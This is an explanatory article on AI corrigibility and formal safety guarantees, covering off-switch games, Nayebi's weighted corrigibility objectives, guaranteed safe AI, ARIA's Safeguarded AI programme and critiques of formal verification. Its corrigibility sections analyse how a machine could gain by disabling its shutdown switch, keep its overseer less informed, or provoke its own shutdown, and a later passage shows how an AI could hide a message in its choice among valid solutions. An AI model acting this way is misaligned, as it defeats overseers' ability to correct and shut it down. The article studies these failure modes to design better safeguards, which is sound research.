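If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always wait. The person agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If the person can see the full version number, the pair could avoid the −5 and still run type B code on version 1.1, but the person must know that the code is type B. The assistant can convey this only by waiting when the code is type B and running type A code without waiting. That policy averages 4/3, while always waiting would average 7/6. The extra information made this new combination of outcomes possible, but only if the assistant waited less.

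Letting the assistant send messages does not reliably help. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message changes the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Deference is safe again once the assistant can report everything it has observed. In the File Deletion game, an assistant that always waits and states the type of code earns an average of 2, because the person can then refuse both bad combinations. A modern AI system that has read a million lines of code can't give its supervisor an equally complete report.

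These results describe the best possible pair of policies, and finding that pair is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large games. Garber and colleagues therefore also studied a person who ignores what the assistant's request for permission implies. Giving this person more information can still make the assistant defer less, and it can even lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the person less informed.

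Garber and colleagues argue that a policy can earn the person more and still be a safety problem, because the payoff in a model rarely captures everything a person cares about. If it leaves something out and the assistant acts without asking, the person loses the chance to object.

### Making deference the first objective

In all these games, the machine defers only when deferring raises the expected reward. Researchers have also tried to make a machine accept correction regardless of what it believes about the reward, a property they call corrigibility. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for such a machine: it should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown switch, not try to get the switch pressed, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job.

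*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) designs a safety layer for reward-maximising machines and proves that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a proposal to break the third requirement deliberately by making shutdown the machine's primary goal. Such a machine would not resist being shut down, but it might misbehave to make somebody shut it down.

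*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine five objectives and combines them in a weighted sum, with weights that rank them. The weights below are one set that meets the conditions when the task is worth between −20 and +20 and any side effect carries the full penalty.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 400 |
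| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch works as it would have if the machine had done nothing, otherwise down to −1 | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 200 |
| Low impact | 0 if the machine leaves other goals as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 100 |
| The task | −20 to +20 | 1 |

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single decision in the game with private information. Under this theorem, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and has no side effects, and then does the task as well as those limits allow. The proof replaces one bad choice at a time. Replacing "act at once" with "wait" gains 800 from deference and loses at most 400 from truthfulness, 100 from side effects and 40 from the task, so the total rises by at least 260. Replacing a lie with a true statement also gains at least 260, and removing a side effect gains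 at least 60.

This argument doesn't depend on the person's error rate or the machine's confidence, so the machine waits even in the cases where the robot in the earlier examples would not. In the File Deletion game it waits every time and can also report the type of code, so it can earn the full 2. This follows directly from the first objective, which rewards the machine for waiting. The remaining difficulty is measuring truthfulness and side effects correctly. If the smallest possible side effect scored −0.01 instead of −1, low impact would need a weight above 4,000, and the weights above it would have to rise too.

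Unconditional deference also reduces the benefit when the supervisor is often wrong. If the supervisor is wrong half the time, the machine in the running example earns 2 by waiting but would earn 4 by acting. If the supervisor is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, waiting does more harm than good on average. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, using an example in which the supervisor approves every action and every action is harmful. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the supervisor stops the machine whenever their information suggests that stopping is better, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

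### Learned objectives and repeated decisions

A real machine would have to learn these five objectives from data. Nayebi's second theorem allows for two errors: $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, the largest gap between the learned total and the true one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, the amount by which the machine's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or has a side effect is then at most

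$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

where the $\Delta$s are the three margins, here 260, 260 and 60. To keep the probability below 0.001, the two errors together must stay below about 0.041. Even with perfect planning, the learned total has to be within about 0.01 of the true one, on a scale where a single lie changes it by 400.

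The abstract describes objectives learned with a small mean-squared error, but the theorem holds only if the error is small in every possible history, including those that never occurred in training. The shortfall $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is also defined using the true objectives, so nobody can measure it without already knowing those objectives, which the machine was supposed to learn.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the machine makes many decisions in a row, because later rewards can outweigh the loss from a breach now. Suppose the person is about to switch the machine off permanently, after which it would receive no reward. With the weights above, disabling the switch lowers the machine's score by at most 1,240 in that round: 800 for deference, 300 for the switch, 100 for side effects and 40 for the task. The machine can then "wait for approval" with the switch disabled and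 receive 400 each round. The objective that protects the switch adds no further penalty, because it compares each step with doing nothing at that step, and the switch would stay disabled either way. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the later rewards add up to nearly 3,600.

Nayebi's third theorem rules this out by requiring every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}$$

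where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is a cap on the size of one round's total, here 1,020. With these weights, $\gamma$ must be below 0.029. Nayebi's appendix suggests that suitable weights exist for any $\gamma$ up to 1/3 in the best case, but it reaches that figure by raising one weight at a time. With the weights in their required order, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of $B_{\max}$, so no set of weights works unless $\gamma$ is below 1/11. A machine like that gives a reward two rounds away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas reinforcement learning commonly uses values such as 0.99.

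For larger values of $\gamma$, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. But clipping them to the same range in every round also caps the margins, so the condition still fails once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2. When $\gamma$ is below 1/11, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than elevenfold with each additional round, so it soon exceeds 1 unless the errors are nearly zero.

The third theorem also guarantees people a benefit over many rounds if the task is worth at least $B$ on average after every safe history. But $B$ is also the most the task can ever be worth, so the condition holds only if every safe round is as good as possible, and the formula then permits no error. Another part concerns a "control meter" that rises from 0 to 1 as people lose oversight. Even if the machine commits none of the listed failures, the bound allows a 96% chance that the meter passes 0.9 within ten rounds.

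Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the new version appeared in workshop proceedings in February 2026. In the first version, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and proposed ways to compute each objective for existing language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to measure deference. In the revision, Nayebi dropped that claim and acknowledged that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs". Nayebi also corrected how the machine measures its side effects, which are now compared with how the world would have developed without the machine's action rather than with a world in which nothing changed. The condition on the margins is the same in both versions. In both, Nayebi also assumes that the five objectives stay in place, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether a machine altered by an attacker will ever violate them.

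## How would a system be proved safe relative to a model of the world?

The designs for deference depend on what happens inside the machine, such as its beliefs about people or the objectives it has learned. Another approach treats the machine as untrustworthy. It may propose an action or a piece of software, but the action isn't taken and the software isn't run until a separate checker has confirmed a proof that the consequences are acceptable.

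### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious version of this approach. Its premise is that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible. Powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Processors would run nothing else, and dangerous equipment would also require proofs. Suppose terrorists tried to use AI to design a virus, order the DNA and spread the virus with drones. The design program, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all four checks.

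Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software in use would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network. Neural networks are good at learning, but once they are trained, ordinary code could do the same work and would be easier to verify. An AI system would either write that code directly or extract it from a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that producing such code could be harder than modelling the system's surroundings, because a skilled policy may be more complex than the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

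Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety from a hostile superintelligence requires a proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. For a machine with finitely many states, the argument is correct in principle, because a list of every state the machine can reach is itself a proof. But the list may be far too long for anyone to write down or check, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever find a usable proof.

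### Grades of model, specification and verifier

A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It allows the AI system to remain an opaque neural network, as long as a verifier can establish a quantitative guarantee about it from a world model and a specification. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

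Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
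| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
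| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed in the model |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

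A simplification is sound if it never excludes something that could happen. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand the checker but not the proof.

A designer can combine levels, for instance using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. The highest level isn't always the most useful. Without a world model, a verifier can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that a controller never sends a command above a certain voltage, but not that those commands won't hurt anyone.

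### A power grid, step by step

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration. The simplified example below uses invented numbers.

When demand on a grid exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls. Suppose a neural network controls a set of batteries that keep a small grid at 50 hertz, and relays start to disconnect customers if the frequency falls to 49.2.

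The model's state $k$ is how far the frequency is below 50 hertz, in steps of 0.1 hertz. It runs from 0 (50 hertz) to 8 (49.2 hertz). A realistic model would also include the generators, the power lines and the charge in each battery.

**The uncertainty.** Each minute that the network is in control, the frequency falls by one step with probability at most 0.1. Otherwise it rises by one step, or stays at 50 if it is already there. Because 0.1 is only an upper limit, the probability can change from minute to minute with the weather and people's habits.

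**The specification.** Dalrymple's example of a specification compares the AI system with inaction:

$$\Pr(\text{someone is harmed with the AI, but would not have been if it had done nothing}) < 10^{-4}$$

Here harm means that the relays disconnect customers at some point during the day. "Doing nothing" has to mean leaving the grid to its existing controls. If it meant no control at all, a blackout would probably happen anyway, so a blackout that the AI caused would not count against it. Proving that the total probability of a disconnection is below $10^{-4}$ is enough, because only some disconnections count against the AI.

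**The certificate.** The verifier now needs evidence that the grid meets this bound in the model.

### How a certificate works

A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property and that a simple procedure can check. For models with probabilities, one common kind is a supermartingale, which gives every state a score, with high scores for unsafe states. The expected score never rises from one step to the next, so a system that starts with a low score is unlikely to reach a very high one. For models without probabilities, a barrier function can serve as the certificate. Its value separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, and the system never crosses the boundary between them.

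For the grid, let the score be $V(k) = 9^k$. It is 1 at 50 hertz and $9^8 = 43{,}046{,}721$ at 49.2 hertz.

1. Below 50 hertz, let $p$ be the probability that the frequency falls, so $p$ is at most 0.1. The expected score one minute later is largest when $p$ is exactly 0.1:

$$p\cdot 9^{k+1} + (1-p)\cdot 9^{k-1} \;\le\; 0.9\cdot 9^k + 0.1\cdot 9^k \;=\; 9^k$$

The expected score therefore doesn't rise.

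2. At 50 hertz the frequency can't recover any further, so the expected score can rise slightly. It is at most $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$ one minute later, an increase of 0.8.

3. A day has 1,440 minutes. If the grid starts at 50 hertz and the score stays fixed once the frequency reaches 49.2, the expected score at the end of the day is at most $1 + 0.8 \times 1{,}440 = 1{,}153$.

4. Every day on which the frequency reaches 49.2 ends with a score of 43,046,721, and no day ends with a score below zero. The probability of such a day therefore satisfies

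$$\Pr(\text{disconnection}) \;\le\; \frac{1{,}153}{43{,}046{,}721} \;\approx\; 0.000027$$

This is below 0.0001, so the grid meets its specification in the model. A strict supermartingale would not allow the increase in the second step. Allowing a small fixed increase makes the bound grow with time, so the guarantee covers one day rather than all future days.

The certificate is nearly as tight as possible. If the probability of a fall is always 0.1, the exact probability of a disconnection during the day is about 0.000024. If the probability of a fall is really 0.2, the certificate no longer applies, and the probability of a disconnection is about 0.01, roughly 400 times higher.

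### When no proof is found

The limit of 0.1 is partly a claim about the neural network, since a bad network would drain the batteries at the wrong time. If the verifier cannot prove that claim, one option is to retrain the network. If the verifier finds situations in which the specification fails, developers can add them to the training data.

Another response is to verify each command while the grid is running. Dalrymple describes a design with a simpler backup controller, which has to be safe but not efficient. Before the neural network's command takes effect, the verifier must prove that the backup would still be very likely to restore the grid afterwards. If it can't, or if it runs out of time, the backup takes over. The verifier has already proved, one step earlier, that the backup is very likely to recover from the current state. The argument is an induction like the one for the warehouse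 robot, and nobody has to analyse the network.

Suppose the limit of 0.1 applies to the backup, which stays in control until the frequency is back at 50 hertz. The same score shows that the probability of reaching 49.2 hertz first is at most

$$\frac{9^k - 1}{9^8 - 1}$$

From 49.7 hertz this probability is about 0.000017, and from 49.6 hertz it is about 0.00015. If the verifier allows at most 0.0001, it can approve only commands that are certain to keep the frequency at 49.7 hertz or higher. The probabilities also add up over the day, so the backup can take over from 49.7 hertz five times, but a sixth would bring the total above 0.0001.

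A network that often triggers the backup would therefore be of little use, even if the grid were perfectly safe. Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the proof easier by having operators approve a system for a limited period. After that, the system would switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again, so the proof would have to cover only that period.

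### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking the grid certificate took a few lines of arithmetic, but finding it was harder because somebody had to think of using powers of 9. Proofs in general are also easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, whereas a checker reads only the string it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the formal mathematics language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

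Good intermediate steps make the search for a proof much shorter. A prover looking for a proof of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion strings to search. If it can guess a statement that divides the proof into two halves of 20 symbols, it has only about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at finding such statements because these models can plan a proof informally before filling in the details.

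A realistic grid probably has no simple formula like $9^k$. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann proposes training a second neural network to compute the score. The training would do the difficult search, and a small trusted checker would then test whether the result is a valid certificate. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on supermartingale certificates by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham.

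Checking a learned certificate can still take a lot of computation, because its conditions must hold in every state. If a grid model has ten quantities and the checker divides each into 100 ranges, there are $10^{20}$ combinations. The checker must handle large groups of states at once, which is easy for $9^k$ but can be difficult for a neural network.

### What AI systems can now prove

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro identified two hard steps: writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. They acknowledged that AI could not yet do this well enough for their plan. By late 2026 AI systems were producing such proofs for widely used software.

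Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, an average of about 1.5 million per library. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually runs automated tests on open-source software, so their code had already been tested heavily.

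*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in compiled machine code. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents searched for proofs on their own, and a proof counted only if Lean's checker accepted it against the approved specification.

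The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines but rest on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions that people have to trust. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents verified a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

These projects show that AI can now supply proofs on a scale that used to be impractical. They are much weaker evidence that it can supply the other two parts of a guarantee for something like a power grid. A program's environment is mostly a processor, whose manufacturer publishes an exact description of what each instruction does, but nobody has a comparable description of how households will use electricity next winter. The verified programs are also ordinary code, so the projects don't show that AI can prove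 the safety of a large neural network.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and will have to audit these carefully. A similar concern has already arisen in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, cautions that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody has done those tests systematically. An AI system that writes both the theorem and its proof could correctly prove the wrong statement.

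Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and they want people to keep control of the specification. The Signal project divided the work in a similar way.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the largest attempt to build all three parts of a guarantee. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, and has a budget of £59 million.

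The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. Experts and AI models would write the world model and the specification together. Other AI models would search for a certificate, and modified reinforcement learning would produce a controller that was easier to verify. Developers could deploy the controller only after a verified checker accepted the certificate. An updated edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) relaxed the requirement for proofs and also allowed estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit, provided developers combined them with a deliberate search for failures.

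The programme also had a political purpose. Dalrymple hoped to persuade the main developers and governments to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He argued that they could rationally agree to this if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A successful controller in one narrow field, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, would help convince them.

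ARIA had planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million for the programme's machine-learning branch, but it cancelled the branch in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. He had also come to think that ARIA would probably not select any of the applicants.

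ARIA then dropped its plan for a second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. The programme had assumed that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available, and that assumption had proved wrong. A gatekeeper cannot restrain people who have direct access to a powerful model and choose not to use the gatekeeper.

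Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her May 2026 plan moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. In it, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

ARIA thus gave up its own effort to train AI systems that could be certified, dropped the next round of demonstrations on physical systems, and no longer expected that a gatekeeper would soon be required for using powerful AI. It kept the work on a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, and on tools that help people audit them. It also let the first round of projects on physical systems finish. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann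 still hopes to verify physical systems later, including systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

The new emphasis changes what the proofs are for. After the change of plan, Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could protect a water system from an attack by AI, but verifying it would prove nothing about how an AI system running the water system would behave.

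Cybersecurity does have a precedent. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA now wants to test whether AI can produce such software faster and at lower cost. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams will build verified components in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each one. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether progress by then will justify another round of funding for applications beyond cybersecurity.

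## Can the model and the specification be good enough?

Most published criticism of formal guarantees concerns the world model and the specification, because a proof checker takes both as given. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules. Even if they did, he argues, nobody could measure the starting state of a human body precisely enough to apply them. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI system behaves over short periods.

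Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail. Their proof did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

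### Proving that DNA is harmless

The plan of Tegmark and Omohundro for stopping terrorists from making a virus called for DNA designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson works out what such a proof would require:

1. Somebody has to define harm. A DNA sequence could encode a new virus, but a person could also insert it directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
2. The world model has to predict what the sequence does in a body. Dickson thinks that for a new virus this means simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell, of two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
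3. The simulation needs a starting state. Google's 2024 map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.
4. The buyer has to know that the synthesiser on the bench is the machine that the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library that about a million programmers use, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

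Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had something much simpler in mind. A governing body would sign the sequences it considers safe, and synthesisers would refuse all others. The specification would then be "the machine makes a sequence only if it carries a valid signature", which contains no biology. The proof would cover the code that checks signatures and the sensors that erase the machine's cryptographic keys if somebody tampers with the machine.

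This resolves the problem with the first three steps but weakens the theorem. The governing body's judgement becomes part of the trusted base, and if it signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make that sequence without violating its specification. The reply also narrows what the 2023 paper appeared to promise, so Dickson was criticising a claim the paper did appear to make. The fourth step remains a problem because tamper sensors protect a machine only after it leaves the factory, so the buyer still has to trust the factory. Dickson expects guarantees about physical machines to require continuous inspections.

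Ammann, the director of ARIA's programme, defends a different version in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to pair each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair would let the virus in, without predicting the course of an illness. Each model covers a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, this would require 90,000 small simulations instead of one simulation of a body.

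The test is cautious, and Ammann acknowledges that it would reject some useful gene therapies. It could also pass some dangerous sequences. Herpesviruses use several proteins together to enter cells, which a check of single pairs could miss, and a sequence that encodes no virus may still encode a toxin. Ammann says that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. Her proposal shows that Dickson's whole-body simulation is not the only possible route to a biological guarantee, though nobody has yet shown that her approach works.

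### Loose models that are still true

Ammann's general answer to Dickson is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The power-grid model, for example, put only an upper limit on the probability of a fall in frequency. Such a model doesn't need complete initial conditions, because it covers every starting state within a range.

Omohundro adds that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant:

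$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$$

If the spring's stiffness $k$ is 200 newtons per metre and the energy $E$ is at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 0.1 metres from its resting point, however long it swings. This bound still holds if the model leaves out friction, which only removes energy, but it would fail if the modeller had overlooked a motor that adds energy. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that complex systems built from neural networks are very unlikely to have such neat simplifications.

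Omohundro also disputes the premise that physics lacks complete rules. He says the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience, away from black holes and extreme energies. Another commenter replied that nobody could use those laws alone to work out how water freezes under pressure. Physicists get from particles to ice through approximations that they choose with the help of experiments on ice. Dickson's position is stronger here, because a law that nobody can calculate with doesn't supply a usable world model, and Omohundro himself relies on engineering handbooks full of measured values, such as the fatigue load of a ball bearing.

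Measured values can be good enough for a bridge, where nobody is searching for the conditions under which they fail, but Omohundro stresses that a powerful AI adversary would search for them. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells, which can expose cryptographic keys. A proof about the software assumes that memory keeps what the program wrote, so the attack can succeed even if the proof is valid. Omohundro proposes modelling the chip's electrical behaviour as well, then generating programs that provably never produce the dangerous access patterns. That is a much larger modelling task than the software proof, but chips are among the best understood objects that people make.

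Dickson and his critics also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. He wrote that advocates mostly want failure rates of 0%. Commenters pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that a 1% bound on the probability of making a pathogen would be of little interest when people are trying to misuse the machine. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.01, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. But a bound of one in a billion per attempt would be valuable, so his objection applies only to weak bounds.

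Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only moves the problem, since developers still have to convince other people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are written down where other people can inspect them. She considers the approach suitable for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson's essay lists disinformation from chatbots among the threats that formal methods can't address, so Dickson and Ammann agree on that example. They disagree about how much safety would come from applying the approach in the suitable fields.

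### Why "no harm" is harder than "no collision"

A rule against collisions can be a single line of mathematics:

$$\text{distance}\big(\text{robot}(t),\ \text{person}(t)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every time } t \text{ during the shift}$$

The world model needs only positions and speeds, and anyone can tell afterwards whether the robot complied. In 2015, researchers proved a theorem of this kind about part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, assuming that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical fault.

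Harm has no such formula. It can occur years later and far away, through people who never used the machine. Judging it also requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads people because somebody posts it out of context. A rule against false images would allow it, but applying a rule against misleading images would require modeling the minds of everybody who might see it.

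Similar trouble arises even between computers. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepted that a programmer can prove that software never runs two motors in opposite directions. He then imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug in it. A proof that the program breaks nothing else would have to cover, besides the program's own behaviour, every system it might reach and every way each could break.

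Omohundro would begin with coarse rules that many systems can share. All software could carry proofs that it never reads memory outside its limits, never exposes private information and never loops forever. He believes that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. But his examples for physical machines are that robots and cars shouldn't crash into things, which is easy to specify, or harm humans, which is extremely hard to specify. Hatfield-Dodds suggests that anyone who thinks the hard kind is within reach try writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who does legitimate research on dangerous subjects.

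A door lock is a simpler test case. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Suppose the specification defines a pick as a thin rigid tool that pushes the lock's pins one at a time, and a proof shows that no such tool opens the lock. A burglar then uses a device that one of the paper's readers described, a false key with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts. The key uses its sensors to find the right shape and opens the door, and the burglar robs the house. The lock still meets its specification, because the device isn't a pick as defined.

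Omohundro would respond by physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that stores the correct pattern, so that probing the first reveals nothing about the second. He would also define the attacker more broadly, up to any agent that obeys the laws of physics. Each broader definition closes some gaps but requires a more detailed world model, because the proof has to cover everything the attacker might do.

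Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a compact test of the whole approach and bet $10,000 against $1,000 from Ben Goldhaber. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has formally verified a design and made at least three copies of it by the end of 2026, or if an expert then picks one. Goldhaber wins if credible expert attempts to pick the lock have failed by the end of 2027. Goldhaber later put the chance of meeting the timetable below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The lack of attempts is weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, but it suggests that verifying even a small mechanical device is less routine than the proposals implied.

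A correct specification may also leave an AI system too much choice. If 1,024 solutions meet the specification, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, which it could use to send a hidden message or to favour a solution with an effect nobody thought to forbid. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that no other solution meets the specification. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its response could carry only one bit. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, she would instead limit the number of bits the choice can carry.

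For now, the quality of a specification depends on people. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) considers this a good division of labour, since a person has to read only the short statement at the end of a long proof. That works when the statement is that a program has no memory errors. A statement that a system does "no harm" is either long or relies on a word that is hard to define.

### Proofs about neural networks themselves

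Hatfield-Dodds's other objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

Verification is already difficult for much smaller networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, then outputs $\max(0, z)$. A unit is therefore either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

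In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The idea is that a ReLU network can represent any logical puzzle made of yes-or-no variables:

- Let 1 stand for yes and 0 for no, so that "not $a$" is $1-a$.
- The condition "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$, which is 1 if at least one variable is 1 and 0 if all three are 0.
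- For any input $x$ between 0 and 1, the expression $x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 excludes fractions.

An input solves the puzzle if it makes every condition equal 1 and every expression of the last kind equal 0. A tool that could quickly decide whether any given ReLU network has such an input could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this type. Computer scientists have looked for a way to solve these puzzles quickly for half a century.

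A problem that is hard in the worst case is not always hard. Katz and colleagues built a tool, Reluplex, that skips most of the patterns, and used it on drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Tools have since improved a great deal. By 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task was to determine whether small changes to anywhere from one to all of an image's 150,528 input values could change the classifier's answer.

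Properties like that cover a small neighbourhood of one image. They don't establish that the network's answer is right, or that it handles other photographs correctly. For a language model, nobody has a formula over inputs and outputs that means "never deceives the user", so a faster tool would still have no such property to check.

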